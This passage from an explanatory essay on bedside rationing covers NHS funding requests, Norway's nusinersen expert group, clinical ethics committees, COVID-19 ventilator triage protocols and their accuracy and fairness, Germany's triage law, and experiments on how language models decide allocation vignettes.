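In England, doctors do this through individual funding requests, which patients cannot submit themselves. NHS England's *Individual funding requests* (2017) requires the clinician to show that the patient's condition differs from that of typical patients with the same disease. Hertfordshire and West Essex ICB's *Individual funding requests (IFR) for medical treatment* describes one local health board's decision panel, which is led by a lay member and includes doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other lay people, none of whom have treated the patient. The treating doctor can argue as hard as the facts allow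 because someone else makes the decision.

This procedure is poorly suited to the severe cases in the example, because they are a group. Ford's *Accountability for reasonableness* (2015) discusses Ann Marie Rogers, who went to court when her local health service refused to fund the cancer drug trastuzumab. Her oncologist said that about twenty of his patients, including her, would benefit, so she was not exceptional. Twenty similar patients need a different rule, and a panel that considers one request at a time is in a poor position to write it. A doctor who notices such a pattern has to raise it with whoever set the criteria.

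### Following rules without weighing costs

Sigurd Lauridsen's *Administrative Gatekeeping* proposes a role for doctors who work under such rules. They must follow fair limits adopted at higher levels of the health system, but they may not weigh costs in their own clinical decisions. An administrative gatekeeper refuses care when a rule requires her to and otherwise advocates for her patient. Lauridsen thinks unrestricted advocacy leads to distrust, unfairness and overuse of care, while bedside rationing creates unfair inequalities among patients and leaves nobody accountable to citizens.

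Faced with the £600 drug, she would judge the severity of the disease on medical grounds alone. She would prescribe the drug in a severe case and otherwise explain that the health service does not fund it for milder cases. Unlike Ubel's doctor, she would never have to decide whether the benefit was worth the price.

The proposal works only where a rule exists. If no rule covers an extra follow-up visit, an administrative gatekeeper has to offer it whenever it would help at all. The research on prior authorization suggests that approval rules for every cheap service would cost more than they saved. Lauridsen's doctors would therefore probably spend more than Ubel's. They would also be tempted to record a borderline case as severe, the kind of gaming Ubel expected from doctors who never ration.

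Doctors can sometimes help patients get around a limit without gaming the system. Some of the Norwegian cancer doctors in *Rationing cancer treatment* responded to funding limits by enrolling eligible patients in clinical trials or telling them about private care. An administrative gatekeeper could do either with a clear conscience, because neither requires misreporting. Exaggerating a diagnosis, by contrast, makes it impossible to apply the criteria fairly.

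### Norway's expert group on nusinersen

Norway asked a group of specialists to apply criteria when it began to fund nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy. This rare genetic disease progressively weakens muscles, and without breathing support, most infants with the most severe type die before age two. In February 2018, a national board agreed to fund the drug for patients under 18. It cost about €300,000 per patient per year before a discount. The manufacturer, Biogen, insisted on secrecy in return for the discount, so the public never learned the actual price, which violated the publicity condition.

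The criteria for starting treatment covered genetics, breathing and, for a milder type of the disease, age at first symptoms. The group had to consider stopping treatment if a patient's scores on movement tests fell or their breathing got worse.

For *Priority setting at the clinical level* (2021), Magelssen, Rasmussen and colleagues interviewed six of the group's members in March 2020. Over 25 months, 66 patients had received the drug. The group had reviewed 54 of them after 14 months of treatment and had not stopped the drug for anyone. It had refused only one patient, mainly because of age.

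One reason is that the drug worked better than expected. But the members also interpreted the criteria generously. When a child's score fell, the physiotherapist might note that the child had slept badly or had recently had surgery, and the group would allow another four months. It wanted to count benefits that the tests missed, such as more energy or better control of a wheelchair. Parents dreaded the tests, and some reduced their child's hours on a ventilator beforehand to show that the child's breathing had not deteriorated.

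The members said they were too close to the patients, as their doctors and advocates, to be comfortable stopping treatment without convincing evidence of decline. They expected complaints, media attention and a loss of trust, and several might have wanted an outside authority to back a decision to stop. Their mandate did not mention costs, and they did not know which other patients might go without care because of the spending on nusinersen. A single group interview is limited evidence of people's motives, especially as two of the study's authors belonged to the group, but the number of patients whose treatment the group stopped is clear.

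Largely the same people did all three tasks. Pediatricians had proposed the criteria. The group applied them and recommended changes, several of which would have let more patients start or continue treatment. Its members were also advocates for these patients. Patient groups called the age limit of 18 unfair and cruel, but it stayed in place, perhaps because it left nothing to interpret. The criteria for stopping treatment required judgment, and the group never used them to stop a patient's treatment.

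The group did make treatment more equal across the country, and its members found it useful for discussing hard cases. Magelssen and colleagues suggest that, to limit care as well, Norway could give such groups clearer authority to ration or move the decision to someone without ties to the patients. The national board could also refuse more drugs outright. Someone further from the bedside would find it easier to refuse treatment but would know less about the patient, so the treating doctors would still have to supply the facts.

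### Clinical ethics committees

Many hospitals have a clinical ethics committee, a group from several professions that advises on difficult cases. *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* (Magelssen and Bærøe, 2019) considers whether these committees can make bedside decisions more legitimate. Magelssen and Bærøe assume that a committee only advises, whereas some triage committees that hospitals set up during the COVID-19 pandemic could make the decisions themselves.

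Daniels and Sabin wrote their conditions for policies that cover groups of patients. Kristine Bærøe has proposed seven requirements for decisions about individual patients. Among other things, the clinician should look for reasons to depart from a guideline, be impartial, and justify a claim on resources in terms that colleagues who share that aim would accept. An ethics committee can help the clinician do this if its members know enough about setting priorities.

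In one Norwegian case, a patient who needed a ventilator around the clock lived at home with a large team of carers. The municipality wanted to move the patient to a nursing home, against the patient's wishes, to save money and make staffing more consistent. Committee members visited the patient and spouse, then met with officials, carers and hospital staff. The committee advised the municipality to offer future care only in the nursing home. Magelssen and Bærøe question whether the couple took part in the real discussion or only stated their views. The people who might benefit from the savings had no one to speak for them, so the committee had to imagine their interests.

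Another case began with a doctor's question about a lung cancer drug that the public system had not yet decided to fund. Some patients wanted to buy the drug themselves and have the hospital administer it. The committee advised against this, because only patients who could pay would get the drug, and treating them would use staff time and tests. The hospital adopted this advice as policy, and the committee took the question to a national council. Parliament later adopted a similar policy for public hospitals, so elected politicians set the rule, much as Battisti and Mannelli recommend.

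Committee members help decide which questions reach that level by choosing what to pass on. Magelssen and Bærøe also worry that clinicians will adopt a committee's conclusions without working out their own reasons, and that a poorly run consultation will give a bad decision a misleading "stamp of approval". An ethics committee could have given the nusinersen group some of the outside support its members wanted, but the doctors themselves would still have had to decide to stop treatment.

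## Crisis standards of care and triage committees in the COVID-19 pandemic

A clinical ethics committee usually has days to discuss a single patient. In the spring of 2020, many hospitals feared they would run out of ventilators within weeks and have to choose among many patients at once. They prepared crisis standards of care, which are rules for allocating care when demand far exceeds supply. Many of these plans gave the choice to a triage committee whose members were not treating the patients. The pandemic was a rare test of whether institutions can take such decisions away from bedside clinicians.

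### Conventional, contingency and crisis conditions

American hospitals drew on a framework from the Institute of Medicine, a national advisory body. *US Clinicians’ Experiences and Perspectives on Resource Limitation and Patient Care* (Butler, Wong and colleagues, 2020) describes its three stages. In conventional conditions, a hospital works as usual. As resources run short, it moves to contingency conditions and adapts or redistributes what it has to keep care functionally equivalent to normal, for example by putting intensive care patients in a surgical recovery room. If that is not enough, the hospital enters crisis conditions. It then aims to do the most good for the population as a whole, and a triage committee decides which patients get life-saving treatment.

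A formal declaration by the state or the hospital is supposed to mark this last step. Until then, each doctor does her best for her own patients, and whoever comes first usually gets the bed. Afterward, she still treats her patients but no longer decides who gets the scarce equipment.

Under this design, the state or hospital sets the triage criteria, a committee applies them (as an AI allocation agent might), and the treating doctor supplies the facts and remains the patient's advocate.

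A drawback of separating triage decisions from bedside care is that the people who decide do not see the patient. One doctor on a triage committee told Butler and colleagues that members did not want to know some things because knowing them would cause bias. Another member, who worked in critical care, doubted that anyone could judge how sick people were without opening their records and "laying eyes on them".

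### What American states planned

Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020), in *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, looked for every state's plan for a ventilator shortage and found detailed public guidelines for adults in 26 states. Fifteen of these recommended that each hospital form a triage committee independent of patient care. The stated reasons were that a committee would be more objective than treating doctors, spare them conflicting commitments, and reduce their distress. The other 11 guidelines did not discuss who should decide, which presumably leaves the choice to whoever is on duty.

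Twenty-two guidelines discussed taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another with higher priority, and most of them supported it. Colorado's allowed this only after 14 to 21 days. Few of the guidelines explained how to tell the family, how to help the staff who would have to remove the ventilator, or whether removing it was legal.

Eleven states excluded some patients from the start, such as those with metastatic cancer or severe dementia. Some excluded people on dialysis for end-stage kidney disease, who may otherwise live for years. This rule would have excluded Mr. J, the homeless dialysis patient in Rosoff's example, however good his chance of surviving the pandemic illness. Three states advised against any blanket exclusions.

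No guideline mentioned a law to enforce it or a plan for the state to check how hospitals used it. None discussed whether anyone had tested its scoring method. The guidelines therefore met the publicity condition of accountability for reasonableness much better than the enforcement condition.

Individual hospitals were sometimes less open. A clinician in the Midwest or Mountain West told Butler and colleagues in 2020 that their hospital had never shared its triage protocol with the medical staff as a whole. In the South, administrators told a kidney specialist's division that a plan existed but would not share it. The specialist wrote one and sent it in but never really got a response.

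### One priority score for two patients

Of the 26 guidelines, 24 recommended an objective scoring system, and most of those used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. SOFA rates breathing, blood pressure, kidney function, liver function, blood clotting and consciousness from 0 to 4 each. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher total means a sicker patient.

Suppose both patients in the opening example have got worse and need the hospital's last ventilator. The woman's SOFA score is 5 because her lungs are failing and her kidneys are impaired. The man's score is 9 because his infection has affected more organs. In this version, the woman also has cancer that her doctors are treating only to relieve symptoms.

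*Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the point systems of several protocols. The Pennsylvania protocol assigns 1 point for a SOFA score below 6, 2 for a score of 6 to 8, 3 for 9 to 11, and 4 for 12 or more. It adds 4 points for a severe chronic illness. The patient with the lower total gets the ventilator.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Organ failure | 1 point (SOFA 5) | 3 points (SOFA 9) |
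| Severe chronic illness | 4 points | 0 points |
| Total | 5 points | 3 points |

The man gets the ventilator. The protocol also takes off one point for an essential worker and one for someone from a disadvantaged neighborhood. If both applied to the woman, the two patients would tie at 3, and the ventilator would go to whoever was in the younger age group. New York's guideline would give it to the woman even without these adjustments, because it puts everyone with a SOFA score of 7 or less in the top group and does not count her cancer against her. Piscitello and colleagues point out a similar difference between these neighboring states for a patient with a score of 6 and a disease likely to kill within a year.

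Scores like these rank patients by their chance of survival with treatment. If two patients would both die without a ventilator, each one's chance of survival with it equals the benefit of receiving it, so choosing the likelier survivor saves more lives. An intensive care bed is different because some patients would survive without one. In the original example, the woman had the better chance of survival in the unit, but the man would gain more from being there. Allocating by a perfectly accurate survival score would give her the bed, although giving it to him would save more lives on average. Some states' plans do use SOFA to allocate intensive care in general, according to *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025).

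### How well the scores predict survival

SOFA's designers meant it for monitoring intensive care patients with sepsis, not for predicting who would survive. Hermsen and colleagues tested it on 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals between March 2020 and March 2022, nine-tenths of whom had COVID-19. They measured how often a score would rank a randomly chosen patient who died as sicker than a randomly chosen survivor. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. In the ten hospitals reserved for testing, SOFA was right 54% of the time, and New York's three SOFA groups were right 51% of the time.

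Part of the problem is that the score gives most patients the same priority. In those ten hospitals, 77% of the episodes of life support fell into New York's highest-priority group, so a committee that followed the guideline in a severe shortage would have had to draw lots among most of its patients.

Adding the patient's age raised the figure to 62%. SOFA alone predicted death rates of about 13% for patients under 40 and 14% for those over 80, but the actual rates were 5% and 31%. The researchers counted a transfer to hospice as a death, so some of this gap may reflect older patients' decisions to stop treatment.

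Even modest gains in the accuracy of triage can save lives. *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (Herington, Shand and colleagues, 2024) examined how several protocols would have worked on 3,707 admissions in Rochester, New York, with one ventilator for every two patients. Giving priority to younger age groups would have saved about 29 more lives per thousand patients than a lottery. Colorado's protocol, which combined SOFA with chronic illness and age, would have saved 26 more than a lottery, ranking by SOFA alone 17 more, New York's guideline 13 more and Maryland's 8 or 9 more. New York's guideline saved fewer lives than SOFA alone because it treats everyone within a priority group as equal.

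Age is therefore the most useful simple addition to the SOFA score, but many states removed it from their protocols after guidance from the federal Office for Civil Rights. An older person may reasonably object to being given lower priority because of an average for their age group. The same objection applies to any prediction from group data, including SOFA, although the blood tests used in SOFA at least measure something about the individual patient.

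These studies mostly covered the first decision, made when a patient needs a ventilator. New York's guideline also has a committee reassess patients already on one. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) modeled both steps using the records of 674 patients on ventilators at a New York City hospital system in spring 2020. All of them had actually received a ventilator, so the researchers knew who had lived. In the simulation, rationing began once patients were using 95% of the ventilators the system had owned before the pandemic, and it lasted 15 days. About 164 patients were denied a ventilator or taken off one, and nearly all of them were taken off.

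Of the patients who would have lost their ventilators, 44.4% actually survived, compared with 34.8% of those who would have received a reallocated one. The committee would have moved about 154 ventilators, leading to about 71 deaths and saving about 53 lives. The difference in survival rates fell just short of statistical significance (P = .06), and the simulation assumed that everyone who lost a ventilator would die. Still, there is no sign that the withdrawals would have saved lives overall. The guideline's main mistake was to withdraw ventilators from patients who had used them for a week or more and were not improving fast enough. Many of these patients needed more time, and 61% of the group survived.

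Walsh and colleagues then changed the guideline so that the sickest patients in the lowest group lost their ventilators first. The survival rate among patients who lost ventilators fell from 44.4% to 25.3%, because the revised rule selected patients who were already less likely to survive. They tested the revision on the same patients they had used to find the problem, so it might work less well for others.

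Walsh and colleagues' 2026 simulation compares eight ways to allocate ventilators among 2,365 patients, including a lottery, first-come, first-served, and protocols from New York, Pennsylvania, Maryland, California and Saskatchewan. They ran each one 10,000 times. They have published the method but are reporting survival and racial differences separately, so this work does not yet show which protocol saves the most lives. The method shows how much people must decide before they can use a protocol. The researchers had to leave out several criteria, such as "advanced and irreversible immunocompromise", because they could not find a way to apply them to the records, a problem that a committee with only an hour would also face.

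### Race and disability

A score can also be more accurate for one group than for another. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) examined 95,549 Black and white patients who entered American intensive care units in 2014 and 2015. Both groups had a median SOFA score of 4, but Black patients were somewhat more likely to survive than white patients with the same score. Among patients in Pennsylvania's top tier, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients.

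The kidney component seems partly responsible. It uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood that is higher on average in Black patients than in white patients whose kidneys work equally well. The score can therefore make a Black patient look sicker than they are.

Miller and colleagues found that raising the cut-offs by two points for Black patients would roughly equalize death rates among those who qualified for care. On that basis, they estimated that in a severe shortage, with beds only for the top tier, the Pennsylvania cut-offs would wrongly put Black patients in a lower tier in 15.6% of their admissions. In a mild shortage the figure was 2.3%, but those cases made up more than half of all the Black patients who would be turned away under the protocol.

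None of these patients had COVID-19, and findings for patients who did are less uniform. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that at Yale's hospitals, Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a high score, but Hispanic patients were not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* also found higher scores among Black patients, but no significant difference in hospital deaths. One would expect that pattern if the score overstates their risk. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive care patients from before the pandemic, in which SOFA and two other scores overpredicted death for both Black and Hispanic patients.

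The simulations seem to contradict this. Walsh and colleagues concluded in 2023 that New York's guideline would not have worsened existing disparities. In Rochester, Black and Hispanic patients got slightly more than their share of ventilators under most protocols. They got far more under the age-based protocol because they were younger on average. Under that protocol, 60% of Black and 65% of Hispanic patients received a ventilator, compared with 47% of white patients.

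Most of the conflict disappears if we separate a group's share of the ventilators from the accuracy of its scores. Black and white patients may each get half of the ventilators they need, but Black patients still lose out if a Black patient with a score of 8 is healthier than a white patient with the same score. Miller and colleagues raise this objection to studies that only count how many people from each group fall into each tier. Adding age to SOFA does not fully solve the problem. In the first set of hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues studied, 20.5% of life-support episodes among Black patients ended in death, while SOFA predicted 23.6% and SOFA with age predicted 22.7%.

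Disabled people face a more direct obstacle, because many protocols count a chronic condition against the patient. The federal Office for Civil Rights issued guidance in response to objections from disability advocates, and several states revised their rules after the guidance was updated in 2022. According to Walsh and colleagues' 2026 paper, a criterion is especially open to challenge if it does not rest on an individual prediction that the patient will survive to leave the hospital. The 4 points for cancer in the worked example do not rest on such a prediction, because they would count against the woman even if the cancer made no difference to her chance of surviving pneumonia.

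### Shortages the plans did not cover

The predicted shortage of ventilators often did not occur, or other resources ran out first. When Butler and colleagues interviewed 61 clinicians in April and May 2020, some described weeks of work on triage plans that their hospitals never needed. Others lacked nurses, catheters or dialysis machines, which the plans mostly did not cover. A doctor in the South wondered what to do if the hospital had enough beds and ventilators but not enough dialysis, since no one had declared an emergency and so no triage committee would make the decision.

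Doctors responded by giving everyone less dialysis. They shortened sessions, postponed them and waited longer before starting treatment. "Everybody gets a little bit of bad care," one said. Crisis standards fit this situation poorly because they assume that a patient either gets the resource or does not. That is true of ventilators, which two patients cannot usefully share for half a day each, but time on a dialysis machine can be divided. Dividing it spared doctors from choosing who would die, but it was still bedside rationing under the wider definition.

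Longer shortages followed in the pandemic's second year, and some states formally declared a crisis. Butler, Wightman and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in California, Idaho, Minnesota and Texas between December 2020 and December 2021 for *Experiences of US Clinicians Contending With Health Care Resource Scarcity* (2023). The clinicians said the declarations changed little in their daily work. Several felt they had been in a crisis long before one was declared, or without any declaration at all. One said that all the intensive care doctors in Idaho thought a statewide declaration was due, but administrators at their hospitals disagreed.

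Another Idaho clinician had helped write guidelines that were meant to spread the distress of triage among many people. The triage part "never materialized", so the work fell to whoever was at the bedside. At one Idaho hospital, the triage committee never met to compare patients. Beds went to whoever came first, or whoever "was just lucky enough to get that first phone call" when a bed opened. Staff there also kept resuscitating every patient who wanted it, whatever the prognosis, although the drug they used was in short supply, and they had no instructions to do otherwise.

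Elsewhere, doctors made the choices themselves. A Minnesota doctor had two patients waiting for a place in a long-term hospital. When one opened, the doctor sent the patient who was about 50 and moved the 80-year-old to an ordinary ward. "There wasn't a ton of thought," the doctor said. A California doctor stopped offering some very sick patients the day or two of continuous dialysis they would normally have received, partly because it would delay someone else's treatment by four hours. Both doctors decided without a committee or written criteria, and left no record that a colleague could later review.

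Clinicians also had trouble considering patients other than their own. One in California got messages that nine people were waiting for an intensive care bed but knew nothing about them, and felt able to advocate only for the patients at hand. A committee could have considered all of these patients, but only if it covered more than one hospital. An Idaho doctor described a less ill patient in a small hospital four hours away who was in more danger than a sicker patient already in the doctor's unit. None of the scoring systems available there could account for distance.

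Butler and colleagues conclude that plans to protect frontline clinicians from allocating care could be unworkable, and they want those clinicians more involved in planning. The interviews are good evidence that the plans often failed to start. They are weaker evidence of how committees perform once they start, and a sample of 23 people, some recommended by colleagues, cannot show how common either outcome was. Some of the failures have specific causes that a hospital could fix, for instance by letting the doctors in a unit call the committee themselves instead of waiting for a declaration from administrators.

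### A committee that met

The Alcorcón Foundation University Hospital, near Madrid, Spain, set up a triage committee in March 2020, when hospitals in the region were running short of life support and neither the national nor the regional government had issued triage guidelines. Herreros, Ruiz de Luna and colleagues (2022) report in *Operation of a triage committee for advanced life support* that the committee met 19 times between March 19 and April 14 and assessed 181 patients, whose average age was 70.

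The triage committee met at noon. The hospital's COVID-19 team gave it a list of patients who might need life support. The committee first worked out what equipment was free or could become free through transfers. It then judged each patient by expected survival over ten years, ability to manage daily activities, previous quality of life and the chance of recovering from the current illness. In extreme situations, it used age to choose between otherwise similar patients. The committee told the ward and intensive care doctors which patients were candidates for life support and recorded its advice in the patients' notes. It asked for some patients to be reassessed if they got worse.

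The triage committee was less separate from patient care than the American plans recommended. A typical meeting had five or six doctors, including two from intensive care and one from the COVID-19 team. Herreros and colleagues defend this membership because interpreting the criteria requires knowledge of the disease. Families and patients hardly took part, which the researchers consider one of the main problems.

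The committee classed 75 patients as candidates for life support and 106 as non-candidates. Of the candidates, 22 (29.3%) later received life support, compared with 2 (2%) of the non-candidates. Herreros and colleagues take this to mean that doctors almost always followed the committee's advice. That may be right, but the study does not report how many non-candidates went on to need life support. The committee assessed many patients while they were still stable, in case they got worse. If a non-candidate recovered on an ordinary ward, doctors never had to decide whether to follow the advice. The 2% could therefore mean that doctors nearly always followed it or that few non-candidates needed life support.

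Within a month, 22.4% of the non-candidates had died, compared with 14.9% of the candidates. The non-candidates were about six years older on average and had more chronic illness, so their death rate would probably have been higher even with unlimited equipment. Some of their deaths may have resulted from rationing, but the number cannot be determined from the study.

The Spanish committee ruled out more than half of the patients it assessed, while Norway's nusinersen group never stopped anyone's treatment. One likely reason for the difference is that the Spanish doctors, unlike the Norwegian ones, had the competing patients on a single list.

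The results for disabled patients were mixed. The committee classed seven of eight patients with cognitive impairment as non-candidates, along with ten of the twelve who depended heavily on others for daily activities. But it classed six of the ten patients with a congenital intellectual disability as candidates, a higher share than among patients without one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The criteria are still concerning, because someone who has always needed help with dressing and washing would score badly on daily activities whatever their chance of surviving COVID-19.

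### Practice with invented cases

Washington State rehearsed triage in 12 simulations between December 2020 and February 2021, with 41 clinicians and ethicists taking part. Butler, Webster and colleagues observed the simulations for *Perspectives of Triage Team Members Participating in Statewide Triage Simulations* (2022). Each team received short patient files without names and put every patient into one of five categories based on their chance of surviving to hospital discharge. The teams did not know how many beds were free. Others would allocate the beds later, using a lottery among patients in the same category if necessary.

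This split the work further than most plans do, and some members found it a relief. One critical care doctor noted that doctors estimate patients' chances all the time, and that withholding the ventilator happened in a later step. Others kept thinking about the consequences. Members also missed the information they would normally get by looking at someone. "I felt pretty blind," one said. An ethicist noticed that the team had begun calling a patient "he" although the file gave no gender, so removing details had not stopped people from imagining them.

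One critical care doctor said that when in doubt, the team tended to choose the higher category, because overestimating a patient's chances seemed better than underestimating them. This favors the patient being assessed, but it fills the top category with uncertain cases. The lottery is then needed more often, and patients with a clearly good prognosis lose some of their advantage.

The Netherlands had a more detailed national guideline, which hospitals would have been legally required to follow if the health ministry had declared a severe nationwide shortage. Under this guideline, the team moves from one step to the next only if too many patients remain. It first applies fixed criteria for admission, then excludes frailer patients, then compares chances of survival. After that, it gives priority to health workers who caught COVID-19 while protective equipment was scarce, then to younger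 age groups, and finally draws lots. Unlike New York's guideline, the Dutch one never allows the team to take a bed from a patient who still has a reasonable chance of survival.

Abma, Olthuis and colleagues (2023), in *Putting ICU triage guidelines into practice*, asked eight teams from four hospitals to rank invented patients using ICU triage guidelines. In each hospital, one team ranked a first set of eight patients and the other team ranked a second set. The rankings were mostly similar. All four teams with the first set gave the first bed to a 17-year-old who had attempted suicide and the second to a woman who had just given birth.

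The teams agreed less on the second set. A 40-year-old man with Down syndrome, who was otherwise healthy, got a bed in three of the four hospitals. The guideline tells teams to ignore disabilities that do not affect a patient's prognosis in intensive care. A 22-year-old woman who had attempted suicide for the eighth time ranked first in two hospitals and sixth in another, and the fourth did not admit her. Some differences arose from equipment, since one hospital could offer an extra treatment outside intensive care. Some teams also added their own considerations, for example to avoid choosing by age, and the intensive care doctors often had the most influence. Many members did not know the guideline well, even after training.

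Individual clinicians might do worse than a committee. In one of the experiments on inconsistent choices discussed earlier (Heydari, Meyer and Chabris, 2025), 1,256 doctors, nurses and other clinicians chose who should get the only ventilator. Patient A had a 25% chance of survival and would live 11 years if they survived. Patient B had a 21% chance and would live 15 years. When these were the only two patients, 37% of clinicians chose B. Other clinicians also saw a third patient, who had a 16% chance and would live 13 years. Only 1% chose this patient, who was worse off than B on both counts, but the share choosing B rose to 45%.

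The third patient is no reason to prefer B over A. Psychologists call this the attraction effect, and shops can use it to make a product look better by putting a slightly worse one next to it. In a hospital, it would make a patient's chance of getting a ventilator depend on who else is waiting, even if that person will not get it. Heydari and colleagues think their results support fixed policies that independent people apply. But they tested individuals, so the experiment does not show that committees avoid the effect. A Dutch team that ranked patients side by side might well show the effect. A Washington team that rated each file separately would have less opportunity to, and a formula that multiplied the chance of survival by the years gained would always rank B first.

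Asked which policy they preferred for a hospital, 24% of the same clinicians chose doctors' own judgment and another 24% chose a mixed formula. Only 2% chose first-come, first-served, roughly the policy the Idaho hospital ended up with.

### Germany's triage law

Germany tried to regulate triage by statute. Early in the pandemic, its doctors had only professional guidelines. Nine people with disabilities or chronic illnesses asked the Federal Constitutional Court for binding rules, according to an AFP report in Dawn. In December 2021 the court agreed. It held that the lack of any legal protection for disabled people in triage violated the constitution's ban on discriminating against them (Reuters, *German court rules that the disabled must get fair triage treatment*, 2021), so lawmakers had to act.

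Germany's parliament added a section to the Infection Protection Act, which took effect on December 14, 2022. It allowed doctors to choose between patients only by their current and short-term chance of survival, and banned them from taking treatment away from one patient to give it to another with better prospects. Critics argued on the legal site Verfassungsblog in January 2024 that this ban made all the other triage rules practically irrelevant. When a unit is full, most of the possible choices involve someone who already has a bed. The New York simulation gives the critics some support, since nearly all rationing in it took place by withdrawing treatment. It also suggests why lawmakers might want such a ban, since those withdrawals seemed to cause more deaths than they prevented.

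Doctors then brought their own complaints, supported by the doctors' union Marburger Bund. Two of the complainants worked in emergency and intensive care in Bremerhaven, according to *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025), a statement from the regional medical chamber, Ärztekammer Bremen. The court struck the section down in an order dated September 23, 2025, and published that November. The official text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), declares the section void because it is incompatible with Article 12(1) of the constitution, which protects the freedom to practice an occupation.

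The court overturned the triage rules because the federal parliament lacked the power to pass them. Heuking's *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that limits on doctors' professional freedom may be permissible in principle. The medical profession welcomed the ruling as a victory for doctors' own judgment. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in Hessisches Ärzteblatt, the medical journal of the state of Hesse, went further than the court and argued that a statute can never regulate triage, because every such decision has to weigh the individual case.

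The ruling therefore leaves open whether a properly enacted law could bind doctors in the same way. In 2021 the court told "the legislature" to protect disabled people, but four years later it decided that this did not mean the federal parliament, as a critic on Verfassungsblog complained.

Germany's 16 states are now responsible for triage rules. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state disability commissioners urged the states to agree on uniform rules immediately. In a new emergency, doctors in states without triage rules would again have to rely on professional guidelines, which the court found in 2021 to be insufficient to protect disabled patients.

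## How language models allocate scarce care in experiments

People who wrote pandemic triage plans had to put their criteria in writing, but companies that develop language models publish general principles at most. Researchers therefore study how a model weighs one patient's benefit against other people's needs by giving it short written cases, called vignettes, and inferring its priorities from what it recommends.

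An early example came from Isaac Kohane, a professor of biomedical informatics at Harvard Medical School. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) retells his case of a short boy with low growth hormone levels and no clear cause. OpenAI's GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when a researcher told it to take the view of a pediatric endocrinologist, but gave a scientifically grounded reason to refuse the treatment when prompted to take the view of a health insurance representative.

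This may not have been a mistake, since a child's doctor and an insurer's reviewer have different jobs and the model did the one it was given. The danger is that a family who saw only the refusal could not tell how much the prompt had influenced it.

One pair of answers is also weak evidence, especially from GPT-4, which sometimes gave inconsistent answers in another of Kohane's tests. He picked 200 pairs from 1,000 simulated patients and decided whom to prioritize, whom to defer and whom to send to the emergency room. The choices of GPT-4, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude mostly matched his on easy pairs, but much less when both patients had urgent needs. When he added examples of his own decisions to the prompt, GPT-4's choices moved closer to his and Claude's moved further away. Kohane was the only human judge, so his mistakes may explain some of the disagreements. He later co-wrote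 a study that tested 11 models and another that compared models with a panel of doctors.

### Rare diseases and limited budgets

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 vignettes about patients with rare diseases, for whom a single dose of gene therapy can cost more than $2 million. GPT-4.1 drafted the vignettes from data on real diseases. Each vignette set two of the four principles of medical ethics against each other without naming them, and ended with a choice between two defensible actions. Language models playing a clinician and an ethicist criticized the drafts, and six human reviewers then edited or removed implausible ones. Each model answered each case once, with a single letter.

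For each principle, the researchers calculated how often a model chose the option representing it in cases that had one. All 11 models had their highest rate for justice, ranging from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Rates for nonmaleficence varied more, from 31% to 58%. When autonomy conflicted with beneficence, the models tended to choose autonomy.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the justice options into four kinds: helping those in greatest need, correcting unequal access, distributing resources equally, and maximizing overall benefit. Equal distribution was the most common kind among the justice options that models chose, so the researchers concluded that models put it ahead of patient benefit.

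The label "equality" is misleading, however. The study defines equality as a question of whether a therapy costing, say, $2 million a year is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Refusing a useful therapy for that reason is rationing, and has little to do with equal shares in the ordinary sense, such as giving every patient on a ward round nine minutes. The result may therefore mean that these models readily ration expensive care. Whether this was bedside rationing depends on who made the decision, and in most of the vignettes a committee did.

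### Whether the choice depends on who decides

Where a vignette identified the decision-maker, it was a committee in 60% of cases, an individual in 23% and a medical team in 18%. Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the type of decision-maker was associated with the principle a model chose, using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). They found a large association (0.504). The associations were weaker for the patient's ability to decide (0.206), the patient's age (0.181) and the identity of the model (0.067).

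The researchers then looked more closely at GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. The odds that these models chose autonomy were 5.71 times higher when an individual decided than when a committee did, and the odds that they chose beneficence were 4.23 times higher. Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias". If a model chose autonomy in 30% of committee cases, for instance, the 5.71 ratio would imply that it chose autonomy in about 71% of individual cases.

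The researchers used keyword rules to identify the decision-maker in each finished vignette, rather than changing the decision-maker within a case. The committee cases also offered different options from the others. The three GPT models each answered every case, but they could choose justice only when one of the two options represented it. This was true of 108 cases about committees, 9 about medical teams and 2 about individuals.

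This imbalance can produce a large V by itself. Imagine a model that tosses a coin in every case. It answers 100 committee cases that offer justice or autonomy, and 100 individual cases that offer autonomy or beneficence:

| Decider | Chose justice | Chose autonomy | Chose beneficence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Individual | 0 | 50 | 50 |

Cramér's V depends on χ², which measures how far the counts are from those we would expect if decider and choice were unrelated. Here χ² is 100. With *n* choices in a table of *r* rows and *c* columns:

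$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n \times \min(r-1,\; c-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{100}{200 \times 1}} \approx 0.71$$

The coin-tossing model pays no attention to the decider and still gets a higher V than the real models did.

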